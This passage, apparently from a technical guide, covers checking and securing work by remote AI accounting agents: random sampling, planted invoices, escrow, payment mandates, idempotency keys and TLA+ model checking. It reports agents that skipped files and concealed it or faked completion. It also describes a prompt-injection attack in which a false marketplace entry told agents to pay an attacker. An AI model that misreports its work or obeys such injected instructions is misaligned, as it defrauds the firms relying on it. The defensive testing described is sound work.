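The judges in that experiment, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest models, and they read records of the runs without access to the databases. A second agent with the original invoices would have better evidence. But it would have to review many files, and Smyth and colleagues' agents skipped files during that kind of work and concealed it. A program can prevent skipping by giving the second agent one invoice at a time and counting the answers. Using a different model for the second agent should also make it less likely to repeat the first agent's mistakes.

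In attested execution, a sealed area of a processor signs a statement of which program it ran. *A402* (2026) combines this with cryptographic signatures so that a payment becomes final only if the service has run correctly and delivered its result. This works well for a fixed calculation. For the accounting agent, it could show that the agreed program passed all 1,000 invoices to a language model, but not that the model interpreted them correctly. The firm would also have to reveal enough about its program for the company to understand the statement, and many firms use A2A to avoid revealing such details.

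### Checking 60 invoices out of 1,000

Suppose that $D$ of the report's $N$ rows are false and the company checks $n$ rows at random. The chance of finding at least one false row is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

With 5% false rows and 60 checks, the approximation gives $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The table uses the exact formula.

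| False rows out of 1,000 | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 96% | 57 |
| 10 (1%) | 46% | 258 |
| 1 (0.1%) | 6% | 950 |

Checking 60 rows is likely to expose widespread fabrication but can easily miss a few false rows. If all 60 are correct, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the rows are false, but it cannot conclude that none are.

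There can be far fewer false rows than unread invoices. Suppose the agent reads 200 invoices and writes "match" for the other 800. In the honest run 7% of the invoices did not match, so only about 56 of the 800 guesses would be wrong. Sixty checks would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them. The named order line gives the checker another way to catch a guess, because an agent that never opened an invoice has to invent that line too.

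The company must choose the sample after it receives the report. An agent that knows in advance which 60 rows will be checked can do those honestly and invent the other 940 with no chance of detection. A predictable rule, such as checking every seventeenth row, lets the agent do the same.

The firm may worry that the company will pick rows it already knows are wrong. To prevent this, the company chooses a secret random number before the task starts and sends the firm the number's hash. After the report arrives, the company reveals the number, and a program combines it with the report's hash to select the rows. Because the firm already has the number's hash, the company can't change the number after seeing the report. The firm can't tailor the report to the number either, since it doesn't learn the number until the report is in.

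If every invoice has an equal chance of being sampled, one for 4,200 euros is no more likely to be checked than one for 20. The company should check every large invoice and every changed bank account, then sample the rest.

Sampling can also deter cheating. If the firm gains $g$ from an undetected fake report and loses $L$ when the company finds a false row, faking pays on average only if

$$(1-P)\,g > P L.$$

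If the chance of detection is 46%, a penalty of 1.2 times the gain is enough to make faking completion unprofitable, but if the chance is 6%, the penalty has to be about 16 times the gain. Penalties don't stop an agent from being careless, although they give its operator a reason to test it.

### Skills that nobody has tested

Some false reports come from agents that could not do the work. An agent describes its own skills in its Agent Card, and Lotfi and colleagues show how a malicious agent can exploit this. It advertises a skill it lacks, receives a task with confidential data, copies the data and returns an invented artifact. Every step follows the protocol, so no error occurs, and other agents may build on the invented result. A signature on the card confirms who published it but doesn't show that the agent has the skill.

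The text on the card can directly affect which agent gets the work. Eon's engineers, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, describe how their assistant turns each card into a tool description that its routing model reads. They added a switch so that an administrator can let users call an agent by name without letting the assistant choose it.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that a third party sign a statement tying a skill to a particular agent, its key and a period of validity. Before delegating sensitive work, clients would check the statement using a key from a source they already trust. This closed the gap in a formal model, but the signed statement doesn't show how the agent behaves on a given day.

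The company can run its own test by planting ten invoices with known mismatches in the batch. Each can name an account that the company secretly owns, so that any mistaken payment comes back. An agent that reads one invoice in five and writes "match" for the rest would get all ten right only if it read all ten, and the chance of that is about $0.2^{10}$, or one in ten million.

Honest agents also miss things. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Missing one planted defect is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, but missing eight out of ten would be hard to explain as an oversight.

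### Claims that a program can check

Kadaboina's Pramāṇa, the extension that labels each claim by what it rests on, would let a program check many rows without a clerk. A checking function compares each claim with its recorded source and returns one of three outcomes:

- **Verified:** the source supports the claim, so the company can count the row towards its criteria.
- **Rejected:** the source contradicts the claim, so the company can dispute the row.
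- **Unverifiable:** the function could not decide, for instance because the source was unavailable until the agreed time ran out.

The company should treat an unverifiable row as undelivered. Otherwise, a dishonest agent could get bad rows accepted by citing a source that never responds. The company also needs to know what "verified" means for each kind of claim. Unless the agent recorded a score to compare, a claim based on similarity to an earlier case can be marked as verified merely because the similarity calculation ran. Kadaboina advises regulated users to require a score.

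The model checking also confirmed that no claim receives two different outcomes. But Pramāṇa assumes that whoever runs the checking function is honest. Each claim includes the address of a service that can check it, and the company should not rely on that service if the accounting firm runs it.

The company also has to decide which sources to trust and which tool should judge inferences, such as whether "grey task chair" and "office seating, model B" are the same product.

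### Why messages alone cannot protect both sides

Even with better checks, the two sides still have to settle who goes first. The company wants to inspect the report before paying the fee, and the firm wants the fee before handing over the report. An exchange is fair if both sides end up with what they expected or neither gains anything. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) cites a 1999 proof by Pagnia and Gärtner that two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange without a third party.

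A simplified argument shows why. Each message gives something new only to its recipient, so in any completed exchange one side receives everything it wanted before the other does. That side can then stop, while the other is still waiting and can't force a reply. Adding more messages only changes when this happens. A reliable network doesn't help. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for synchronous systems, in which messages arrive within a known time. They found no solution unless there is an identified process that every participant trusts from the start.

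Exchanging the report and the fee in instalments reduces the risk without a third party. If the firm delivers the report in ten parts and the company pays a tenth of the fee for each, neither can lose more than one part or the payment for it. But this protects only the fee and the report, and a false report could cost the company far more if payments to suppliers depend on it.

A trusted third party can mediate every exchange. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two strangers who want to reveal their identities at the same moment. The third party collects both identity cards and then forwards them. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) calls this method foolproof but extremely burdensome, because the third party has to take part in every exchange.

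Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an optimistic protocol for exchanging signatures, which needs the third party only if someone cheats or crashes. Either side can force a timely and fair end without the other's help. A simplified version for the report would work like this:

1. The firm sends the report in encrypted form, such that the third party could also open it.
2. The company pays the fee.
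3. The firm sends the key.
4. If no key arrives, the company shows the third party its proof of payment, and the third party opens the report.

The company pays before it can read the report, so it needs assurance that the encrypted file is what the firm promised. A mathematical proof can provide this if the file contains a signature, but an expert third party would have to apply the acceptance criteria to a reconciliation report. An ordinary contract with an arbitrator works in much the same way, with the signed task log as evidence.

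Escrow protects the client's payment while someone decides whether the task is complete. In the scheme that *TrustedARI* (2026) builds on, the client deposits enough to cover the highest expected cost, and neither side can withdraw it alone. Settlement follows a cryptographic proof of how much of the service the client used. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes it, the client pays into a shared escrow contract, which pays the provider after deducting fees for the platform and an evaluator. An escrow contract cannot inspect a deliverable such as an invoice, so it needs the evaluator's decision or some other evidence that a program can read.

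Other payment methods leave one side open to being cheated. With x402, a standard for paying for individual web requests, payment comes before delivery, so a provider can take the money and send nothing. *A402* aims to fix this with attested execution, but that requires trusting the chip's maker instead, so the impossibility result still applies. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) is a payment profile that covers refunds and delayed delivery, which makes it closer to the invoice task.

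An escrow agreement must also state what happens if nobody acts. If the money goes to the firm by default after two working days, the company has to check the work before then. If it returns to the company, the firm can lose its fee because a clerk forgot to act. Either way, a fee of perhaps 600 euros covers little of the 46,200 euros in wrong payments, so the contract needs separate liability for those.

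### What a payment mandate proves

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, addresses the separate question of whether a buyer authorised what its agent bought. The company's agent could use it to buy the reconciliation service. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the seller first signs a checkout that describes the purchase and its price. A Checkout Mandate then authorises the purchase, and a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Both contain the same hash of the checkout, so neither can be used for another purchase. If no person is present, the agent signs both mandates within limits the buyer has already approved.

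The seller and the payment processor answer with receipts, which, together with the mandates, can later show what each side agreed to. But the seller issues its receipt when it accepts or rejects the mandate. For a service, that may be before the work begins, so the receipt does not show that anyone checked an invoice. The specification also does not cover how to resolve disputes or how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another.

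A valid mandate also doesn't prove that the buyer wanted the purchase. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) point out that AP2 protects the signed data but not the agent messages and tool results that shape a purchase before anyone signs. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight of them as high in at least one kind of deployment, and demonstrated those eight on their own testbed because no complete public deployment was available.

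*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, Ariel University, 2026) reports 33 vulnerabilities in three systems for agent commerce, including 14 in AP2. In an attack on CoralOS, another of the systems, a false marketplace entry instructed agents to send payments to the attacker's account for "regulatory audit purposes". Several cheaper models followed the instruction in 99% to 100% of trials and GPT-4o did so in 68%, while the tested Claude models and Gemini Pro always refused. When the attack works, the signatures are valid and the audit trail looks normal. The company's criteria therefore require each payee to be checked against the company's own supplier file.

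In AP2's sample code, two simultaneous requests can redeem the same payment token. In Louck's test of this kind of race condition, two server processes paid twice in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the delay between checking the token and marking it as used. A single process never paid twice. A separate gateway that checked and marked each token in one step reduced the rate to zero.

The study's 100% success rate follows partly from Louck's definition of a structural flaw as one that an attacker can trigger with certainty under stated conditions. Thirteen of the 14 AP2 findings rest only on reading the sample code. Louck traces three of the 14 to gaps in the specification and three to the Python sample alone, and finds the other eight in both the Python and Go samples. A company that writes its own implementation may avoid the errors in the samples but not the gaps in the specification.

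### When a task reported as failed has already paid

Suppose the accounting agent has sent 400 of the 930 payments, worth 19,800 euros, when its connection to the bank drops. It reports "failed". The agent can't tell a lost request from a lost reply, so it may not know whether the last payment went through. If the company starts a new task for all 930 payments, it pays 400 suppliers twice.

An idempotency key is a unique label that the payer attaches to a payment request to prevent a duplicate payment. The bank carries out the first request with a given key and stores the result. If the same request arrives again with that key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money.

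| Request for invoice 7731 | Key | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 4,200 euros to account 0417 | `inv-7731` | Pays and stores the result |
| The same request after a lost reply | `inv-7731` | Returns the stored result |
| Pay 4,800 euros to account 0417 | `inv-7731` | Refuses, because the key belongs to a different request |
| Pay 4,200 euros to account 0417 | `retry-2` | Pays a second time |

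As the last row shows, the key must identify the debt, not the attempt to pay it. A new A2A task has a new task identifier, and another accounting firm would choose its own labels, so neither is a safe key. The company should assign one key to each invoice before the first task and require every agent to use it. A second agent can then submit all 930 payments, and the bank will make only the missing 530.

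The bank may delete old keys, so the company should check the bank's records before retrying a payment days later. Those records also show payments that an agent made without the agreed key.

In February 2026, Lan, Kaul and colleagues described a related gap in AP2 in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. The protocol did not require sellers to reject a mandate that had already been used, so an agent that retried automatically could buy twice. Their fix gives each mandate a one-time number and refuses a second use. In simulations it blocked every replay, while a verifier with only the standard checks blocked none. The fix took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. AP2 version 0.2, released in April, added defences against replay.

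Refusing a second payment attempt outright prevents a double payment but, unlike an idempotency key, leaves the agent unsure whether the first attempt succeeded. For purchases without a person present, version 0.2 of AP2 forbids the agent to present another of the buyer's advance approvals until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. If that receipt goes missing, the agent has to stop, and a person has to find out what happened.

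### Accepting, disputing or undoing the work

If the checks pass, the company accepts the work and releases the fee. It can also accept part of the work, for example 940 rows, and withhold payment for the rest if the contract allows it.

If one row in the sample is wrong, the company should check a larger sample before alleging fraud. An agent that matched an invoice to a real but incorrect order line may have made a mistake, while one that quoted a line that does not exist probably never looked at the order. In a dispute, the company should list the incorrect rows, the criterion each one fails and the document that shows it. The firm can then correct the report in a new task.

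Undoing an action is harder because the company cannot reverse effects outside its own systems. It can only take another action to offset the first, which engineers call compensation.

| Effect of the task | Compensation |
|---|---|
| A payment that the bank has not yet sent | Cancel it |
| A payment that has reached a genuine supplier | Ask for a refund or deduct it from the next invoice |
| A payment that has reached a fraudster | Ask the bank to recall it, with no guarantee |
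| An entry in the company's books | Add a reversing entry |
| Invoice data sent to a competitor | None |

The company should withdraw the agent's access and find out what happened before it compensates for anything. Requesting a refund for a payment that never left the bank creates a new error. Each compensating payment also needs its own idempotency key, because a supplier's agent that retries a refund can send the money twice just as easily as the accounting agent can.

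## Testing the state rules of a protocol and an implementation

Undoing a wrong payment is slow and uncertain, so the company and the accounting firm should test their controls before the first payment. Most controls work when events happen in the expected order, so a reviewer also has to try unexpected sequences, first in a model of the design and then on the running software.

### Five rules to test

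The controls for the invoice task reduce to five rules.

| Rule | In the invoice task | Where the control runs |
|---|---|---|
| No exit from a terminal state | A completed reconciliation never returns to working | The firm's task store and the company's monitor |
| No consequential action without a matching approval | Every payment has its own approval for that amount, payee and invoice | The bank |
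| No read or write by a non-owner | A supplier cannot read the task or enter its context | The firm's server |
| Every wait ends | No question or access request stays open forever | The company's deadlines |
| Accepted history only grows | Nobody removes or replaces a signed log entry | The company's copy of the log |

Small differences in how a rule is worded change what a test can catch. "Every payment has an approval" stays true if the agent makes the same payment twice under one approval, so the rule must require a separate approval for each payment. Kadaboina's consent model, Anumati, has a history rule under which two lists are append-only and their lengths never decrease. A check on length alone would miss a firm that replaced entry 2 of the log, so the invoice rule should require the new log to begin with the entire old log, unchanged.

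### Safety and liveness

A safety rule requires that something bad never happens, and a single finite run can show a breach. A liveness rule requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite run can show a breach because the good event might still occur later.

Let $s$ be the task's current state, $s'$ its state after the next step, $E$ the four terminal states and $I$ the two interrupted states. The first and fourth rules are then

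$$\Box\,(s \in E \Rightarrow s' = s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Box\,(s \in I \Rightarrow \Diamond\,(s \notin I)).$$

The sign $\Box$ means "at every point of every run", and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later point". The first formula is a safety rule and the second is a liveness rule. The first formula compares two states, so it is not strictly an invariant, which describes only one. A reviewer can turn it into an invariant by adding a variable that stores the first terminal state and requiring the record to match that variable.

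The liveness rule is weak because an agent can satisfy it by alternating forever between working and input-required. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) also points out that a liveness property is false without a synchrony assumption, meaning a limit on how long steps and messages can take. The company cannot assume such a limit for a remote agent that may stay silent, so it can only end its own wait. "No question stays open for more than four hours" is a safety rule, so a test can show a breach in finite time.

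A reviewer who wants a longer list can start from *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025). The paper draws on A2A and MCP to define a life cycle for delegated sub-tasks, with 11 states and 14 properties written in temporal logic, the notation used above. Six of the properties concern liveness, five concern safety and three restrict particular transitions.

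The list of 14 properties needs changes to fit A2A. In Allegrini and colleagues' model, a failed sub-task can go on to a retry or a fallback, whereas "failed" is terminal in A2A. Two properties require the states "error" and "canceled" to be permanent, but none forbids a completed sub-task from going back to "in progress". Another property requires every dispatched sub-task to reach "in progress", but A2A allows an agent to reject the task instead. The paper leaves deriving models from code and checking them to future work.

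### A small model of the invoice task

Model checking means describing a system as a set of variables and permitted steps, then having a program visit every state those steps can reach. The model below covers the company asking to cancel when the accounting agent is about to pay. It leaves out the invoices, the amounts and the network, and treats the whole payment run as one step.

It has four variables: the state in the task record, whether the bank has paid, and how far each of the firm's two programs has got. At the start, the record's state is "working", the bank has not paid, and both programs are idle. Five actions can change these variables.

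| Action | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel program checks | It is idle and the record reads "working" | It may now cancel |
| Cancel program writes | It has checked | The record reads "canceled" |
| Payment program checks | It is idle and the record reads "working" | It may now pay |
| Bank pays | The payment program has checked | The money leaves |
| Payment program writes | The bank has paid | The record reads "completed" |

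Each program performs each of its actions at most once. The rule to test is that a canceled task has made no payment:

$$\Box\,(\text{record} = \text{canceled} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{paid}).$$

The checker starts from the first state, lists every state one action away, then every state two actions away, and so on until it finds no new states. Here it finds 1, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2 new states at each distance, or 13 in total. Two of these states break the rule. The nearer one is four actions from the start, and the path to it is the counterexample.

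| Step | Action | Record | Has the bank paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | working | No |
| 1 | Cancel program checks | working | No |
| 2 | Payment program checks | working | No |
| 3 | Cancel program writes | canceled | No |
| 4 | Bank pays | canceled | Yes |

The five actions can produce ten complete runs, and eight of them break the rule. In the two safe runs, one program finishes before the other begins. An ordinary test would try only these two, since a tester usually cancels a task and then looks for a payment, or pays and then tries to cancel. The design could therefore pass every such test and still fail the first time the two programs overlapped.

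### The guard that removes the counterexample

Refusing every write to a finished task does not remove the counterexample, because the payment in step 4 does not write to the record. With this change, the model has 11 reachable states, and no task leaves a terminal state.

The "payment started" note, which comes before any contact with the bank, does remove the counterexample. The payment program can write the note only while the record reads "working", and the cancel program can write only if there is no note. In TLA+, the cancel program's second action becomes:

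```
CancelWrite ==
  /\ cancel = "checked"
  /\ record = "working"
  /\ ~started
  /\ record' = "canceled"
  /\ cancel' = "done"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<pay, started, paid>>
```

A prime marks a variable's value after the step, and `~started` means there is no note. The second and third conditions are the guard. With the same "working" condition on the final write, the model has 12 reachable states, and none combines "canceled" with a payment.

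This result assumes that the store checks the guard and writes the new state in one indivisible step, because every action in the model is indivisible. If the real store reads first and writes later, the same race can recur even though the model still passes. The reviewer therefore has to compare each action in the model with the code that performs it.

Liveness must be checked separately from safety. If the payment program crashes just after it writes the note, no safety rule breaks, but the record stays "working" forever and the task can't be cancelled. A model that leaves out crashes would not show this failure. The design therefore needs a recovery step as well as the company's own deadline.

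The search covers only one cancel request and one payment run, so it would miss a fault that needs two payment programs. Larger published models have similar limits. Kadaboina checked Anumati with the TLC checker for up to three policy version changes, two changes to the calling agent's capabilities and four recorded decisions per period of consent. All nine properties held, but Kadaboina acknowledges that this does not prove them for larger numbers. A counterexample in a small model is still worth pursuing at once.

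### AgentRFC's checks of five protocols

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, applied model checking to whole protocols in March 2026. They wrote 11 design principles as TLA+ invariants. Eight cover security:

- Agents have verifiable identities.
- Cryptography ties declared capabilities to the agent that declares them.
- Delegation never widens authority.
- Outside text cannot change an agent's controlling instructions.
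- Sensitive actions need explicit consent.
- Every operation leaves an audit record.
- Errors lead to the most restrictive behaviour.
- Credentials end with the session.

The other three require a well-defined message format, a complete session life cycle, and security that survives when two protocols work together.

They ran TLC separately for each principle, because a combined run stops at the first breach and would miss any others. This gave one counterexample for each broken principle. They report 33 specification-level violations across five protocols.

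The paper withholds its full results until the affected projects have had time to respond, but it gives the gaps by layer for four of the protocols.

| Protocol | Layers fully specified | Layers with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Transport security, message transport | Sessions, identity and trust, consent, audit |
| MCP | Transport security | Message transport and the same four |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Transport security, message transport | The same four as A2A |
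| Agent Negotiation Protocol | Transport security | The other five, mostly because the text is too vague |

The total of 33 is hard to turn into a failure rate. Eleven principles and five protocols would give 55 checks, but the paper describes one protocol as failing four of seven checked principles, which suggests that not every protocol was checked against all eleven. The paper's findings on delegation, consent and audit in A2A are design gaps, not breaches of the specification.

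Passing an invariant can also guarantee less than its name suggests. The audit principle requires at least as many audit records as messages, so an agent could write two records for one message and none for the next and still pass. None of the 11 principles forbids leaving a terminal task state, so a reviewer of the invoice task can use the method but needs different rules.

Some faults appear only when protocols are combined. In five combined models, 20 of 21 rules failed. In one pattern, an action that needs consent under one protocol is carried out through another that has no consent step. The accounting agent could do something similar if it took instructions over A2A and paid through an MCP tool. The high failure rate partly reflects the method, because no specification sets security rules for the bridge between protocols, and a particular company's bridge may have its own safeguards.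 A larger study in June by Zheng and colleagues found 30 further failures in eight combined models.

### A weak specification, a faulty implementation or a wrong model

A counterexample alone does not show what needs fixing or who should fix it. AgentRFC sorts the failures into five kinds. The examples here come from the invoice delegation.

| Verdict | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The specification permits the breach | A2A names no owner for a context | Add the rule to the contract and propose it to A2A's maintainers |
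| The specification forbids it, but the software permits it | A library accepts operations on a finished task | Report the bug and upgrade |
| The specification is weak and the software is unsafe | A2A has no version field for writes, and the firm's store accepts outdated ones | Fix the store without waiting for the protocol |
| The model permits something the real system cannot do | The agent pays without a token that the bank always demands | Correct the model |
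| The text supports two readings | After an answer, the task returns to "submitted" or to "working" | Agree on one reading |

The tester can separate the first three only by trying the counterexample on real software. Zheng and Zhang wrote an adapter for each protocol that turns a step in the model into a real call, and ran 42 tests on software kits and reference servers. For example, they quote MCP's documentation as requiring servers to sanitise tool outputs, but found that the reference kit did no sanitising.

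The three Alloy and TLA+ models by Lotfi and colleagues had the narrower purpose of showing that a proposed rule closes a particular gap. In each model, the property being checked failed under A2A's existing protections and held once the missing rule was added. Alloy suited the questions about who may be connected to what, and TLA+ suited the question in which the order of events mattered.

This before-and-after check is good practice for any model, because if a rule has never failed, the reviewer cannot be sure that the model can break it. But the researchers checked remedies for only three of their 11 findings, and they leave compatibility with the official libraries to later work.

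### Agents that depart from a verified design

None of these models describes how a language model decides what to do. A designer can partly compensate by leaving each decision open, so that the checker tries every branch. In the invoice model, the remote agent should be able to write any state at any time, even when an honest agent would be unlikely to do so.

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a verified design helps once real agents run it. A language model wrote rules for a team of agents, TLC searched them for faults, and the model repaired the rules until TLC found none. All 48 designs eventually passed, 30 of them on the first attempt. None needed more than four repairs, and every check took less than a minute, even for a design with 7.7 million states.

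When agents then carried out the tasks, they got stuck in 31.1% of runs with unverified rules and 14.1% with verified ones, even though a clean search had ruled out deadlock in the model. In a related experiment, 8.8% of runs still deadlocked because agents did not follow the verified order of steps. Their prompts described the order, but the monitor checked only that each operation used a permitted channel or lock. For the invoice task, ordinary code should therefore enforce the order of note and payment, because an instruction in the accounting agent's prompt is not enough.

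### Conformance kits

A conformance kit sends requests to a running agent and compares the replies with the specification. A2A has several. Ghumare recommends the A2A Inspector, a web page that shows an agent's raw messages beside a validation report, and the Integration Testing Kit, which A2A's developers run against their own libraries. a2aproject's *a2a-itk* describes how that kit can also pass a task along a chain of agents built with different libraries. *a2a elixir*, the documentation of a library for the Elixir language, describes a separate kit, the TCK, as the official compliance suite.

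Companies that operate agents but don't write libraries can use *a2a-compliance*, which grades any address within seconds and can block a faulty release. According to its documentation, A2A's maintainers have reported that real-world compliance is near zero. The figure is second-hand and comes without a sample, but it is a good reason to run a kit before relying on any of the protocol's guarantees.

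Ghumare's order of work is sensible for a first connection. The developer checks the Agent Card, then sends one message and confirms that the reply is a task. Next, the developer opens a stream and confirms that the first event is the task record. The developer then registers a webhook and shuts down the client halfway through to see whether notifications still arrive.

A conformance kit may test refusals, but only those the specification requires, so it cannot fail an agent for doing what A2A permits. An accounting agent that compares 200 invoices and reports "completed" would pass, and so would a server that lets one client into another's context. Lotfi and colleagues similarly point out that testing in general can find departures from a specification but not gaps that every compliant implementation inherits.

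### Replaying and fuzzing

The company can test its monitor by replaying state reports out of order. The honest run of the invoice task produced seven reports, which can arrive as webhook calls in 5,040 different orders, and a program can try them all on a local copy. Each call only prompts the monitor to read the record, so every order should end in the same local state, "reported complete", with one set of follow-up actions. The program should then repeat the test with some calls sent twice and others missing.

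Testing for races requires more control over timing. To replay the counterexample, the tester pauses the cancel program after its check, lets the payment program make its own check, and then releases both. Sending many requests may not produce this overlap.

State fuzzing looks for faults that nobody has modelled. The tester sends messages in many unusual orders, uses the replies to reconstruct the state machine the software follows, and then examines any path missing from the specification. Lotfi and colleagues credit De Ruiter and Poll with pioneering the method on TLS implementations. Later researchers applied it to the related protocol DTLS and found a way to bypass authentication completely.

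For an A2A server, the tester would send a mix of new messages, cancel requests, subscriptions and answers, including answers to questions the agent never asked. A language model may reply differently each time, which would confuse the reconstruction, so the tester should replace it with a simple program that always gives the same answer. This setup tests how the server handles tasks but not the agent's judgement.

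### A remote agent that lies on purpose

The most direct way to test the company's controls is to run a fake accounting agent that follows A2A's message format but misreports the work. The developer can start from a package such as *dummy a2a*, which runs a local A2A server inside automated tests, and script the false reports. To test access control, the developer can use a fake client to attack a test copy of the firm's server.

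| Test | Target | Expected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Report "completed", then "working" at the next poll | Company's monitor | Keep the terminal state, save both records and alert a person |
| Send the same notification 50 times | Company's monitor | Start no second follow-up action |
| Alternate between working and input-required for four days | Company's monitor | Cancel after three days |
| Go from auth-required to working without a grant, then try to pay | Company's approval records and the bank's test system | Record no approval and make no payment |
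| Ask for 20,000 euros three times | Company's approval program | Refuse the third request |
| Return 1,000 well-formed rows, 50 of them false | Company's acceptance checks | Hold the fee and dispute the false rows |
| Sign two different log entries numbered 4, one for the company and one for its auditor | Comparison of hashes | Reject both as settled history and keep them as evidence |
| Request the company's task from another client's account | Firm's server | Return the same "not found" error as for a task that never existed |
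| Start a task in the company's context from another client's account | Firm's server | Refuse without loading the conversation |
| Overlap a cancellation and a payment | Firm's server | Accept one and refuse the other |

The four-day test can take less than four days if the monitor reads the time from a clock that the tester can move forward. The test with 50 false rows needs repeating because a random sample of 60 rows includes at least one false row only 96% of the time. Over 100 runs, the company should expect about 96 detections, and a much lower number would suggest a fault in the sampling.

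The context test checks for behavior that version 1.0 of A2A does not clearly require, so a firm could fail it and still call its server compliant. The contract should therefore state which requests the server is expected to refuse. It should also give the company permission to run the tests, since an unannounced attempt to read another client's task looks like an attack.

A dishonest firm could supply a compliant server for testing and run different software for real work. Invoices planted in ordinary batches are harder to recognise as tests, so they remain useful after the formal tests end.

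The results also go out of date, because a change to the protocol, a library, the task store or the agent's language model can undo a control that worked the month before. For its own monitor, the company can follow the routine in the A2A project's testing kit, which has a short set of tests for each proposed change and a fuller set every night. But the company cannot see when the accounting firm changes its software, so the contract should require notice and a new round of tests before the next payment run.
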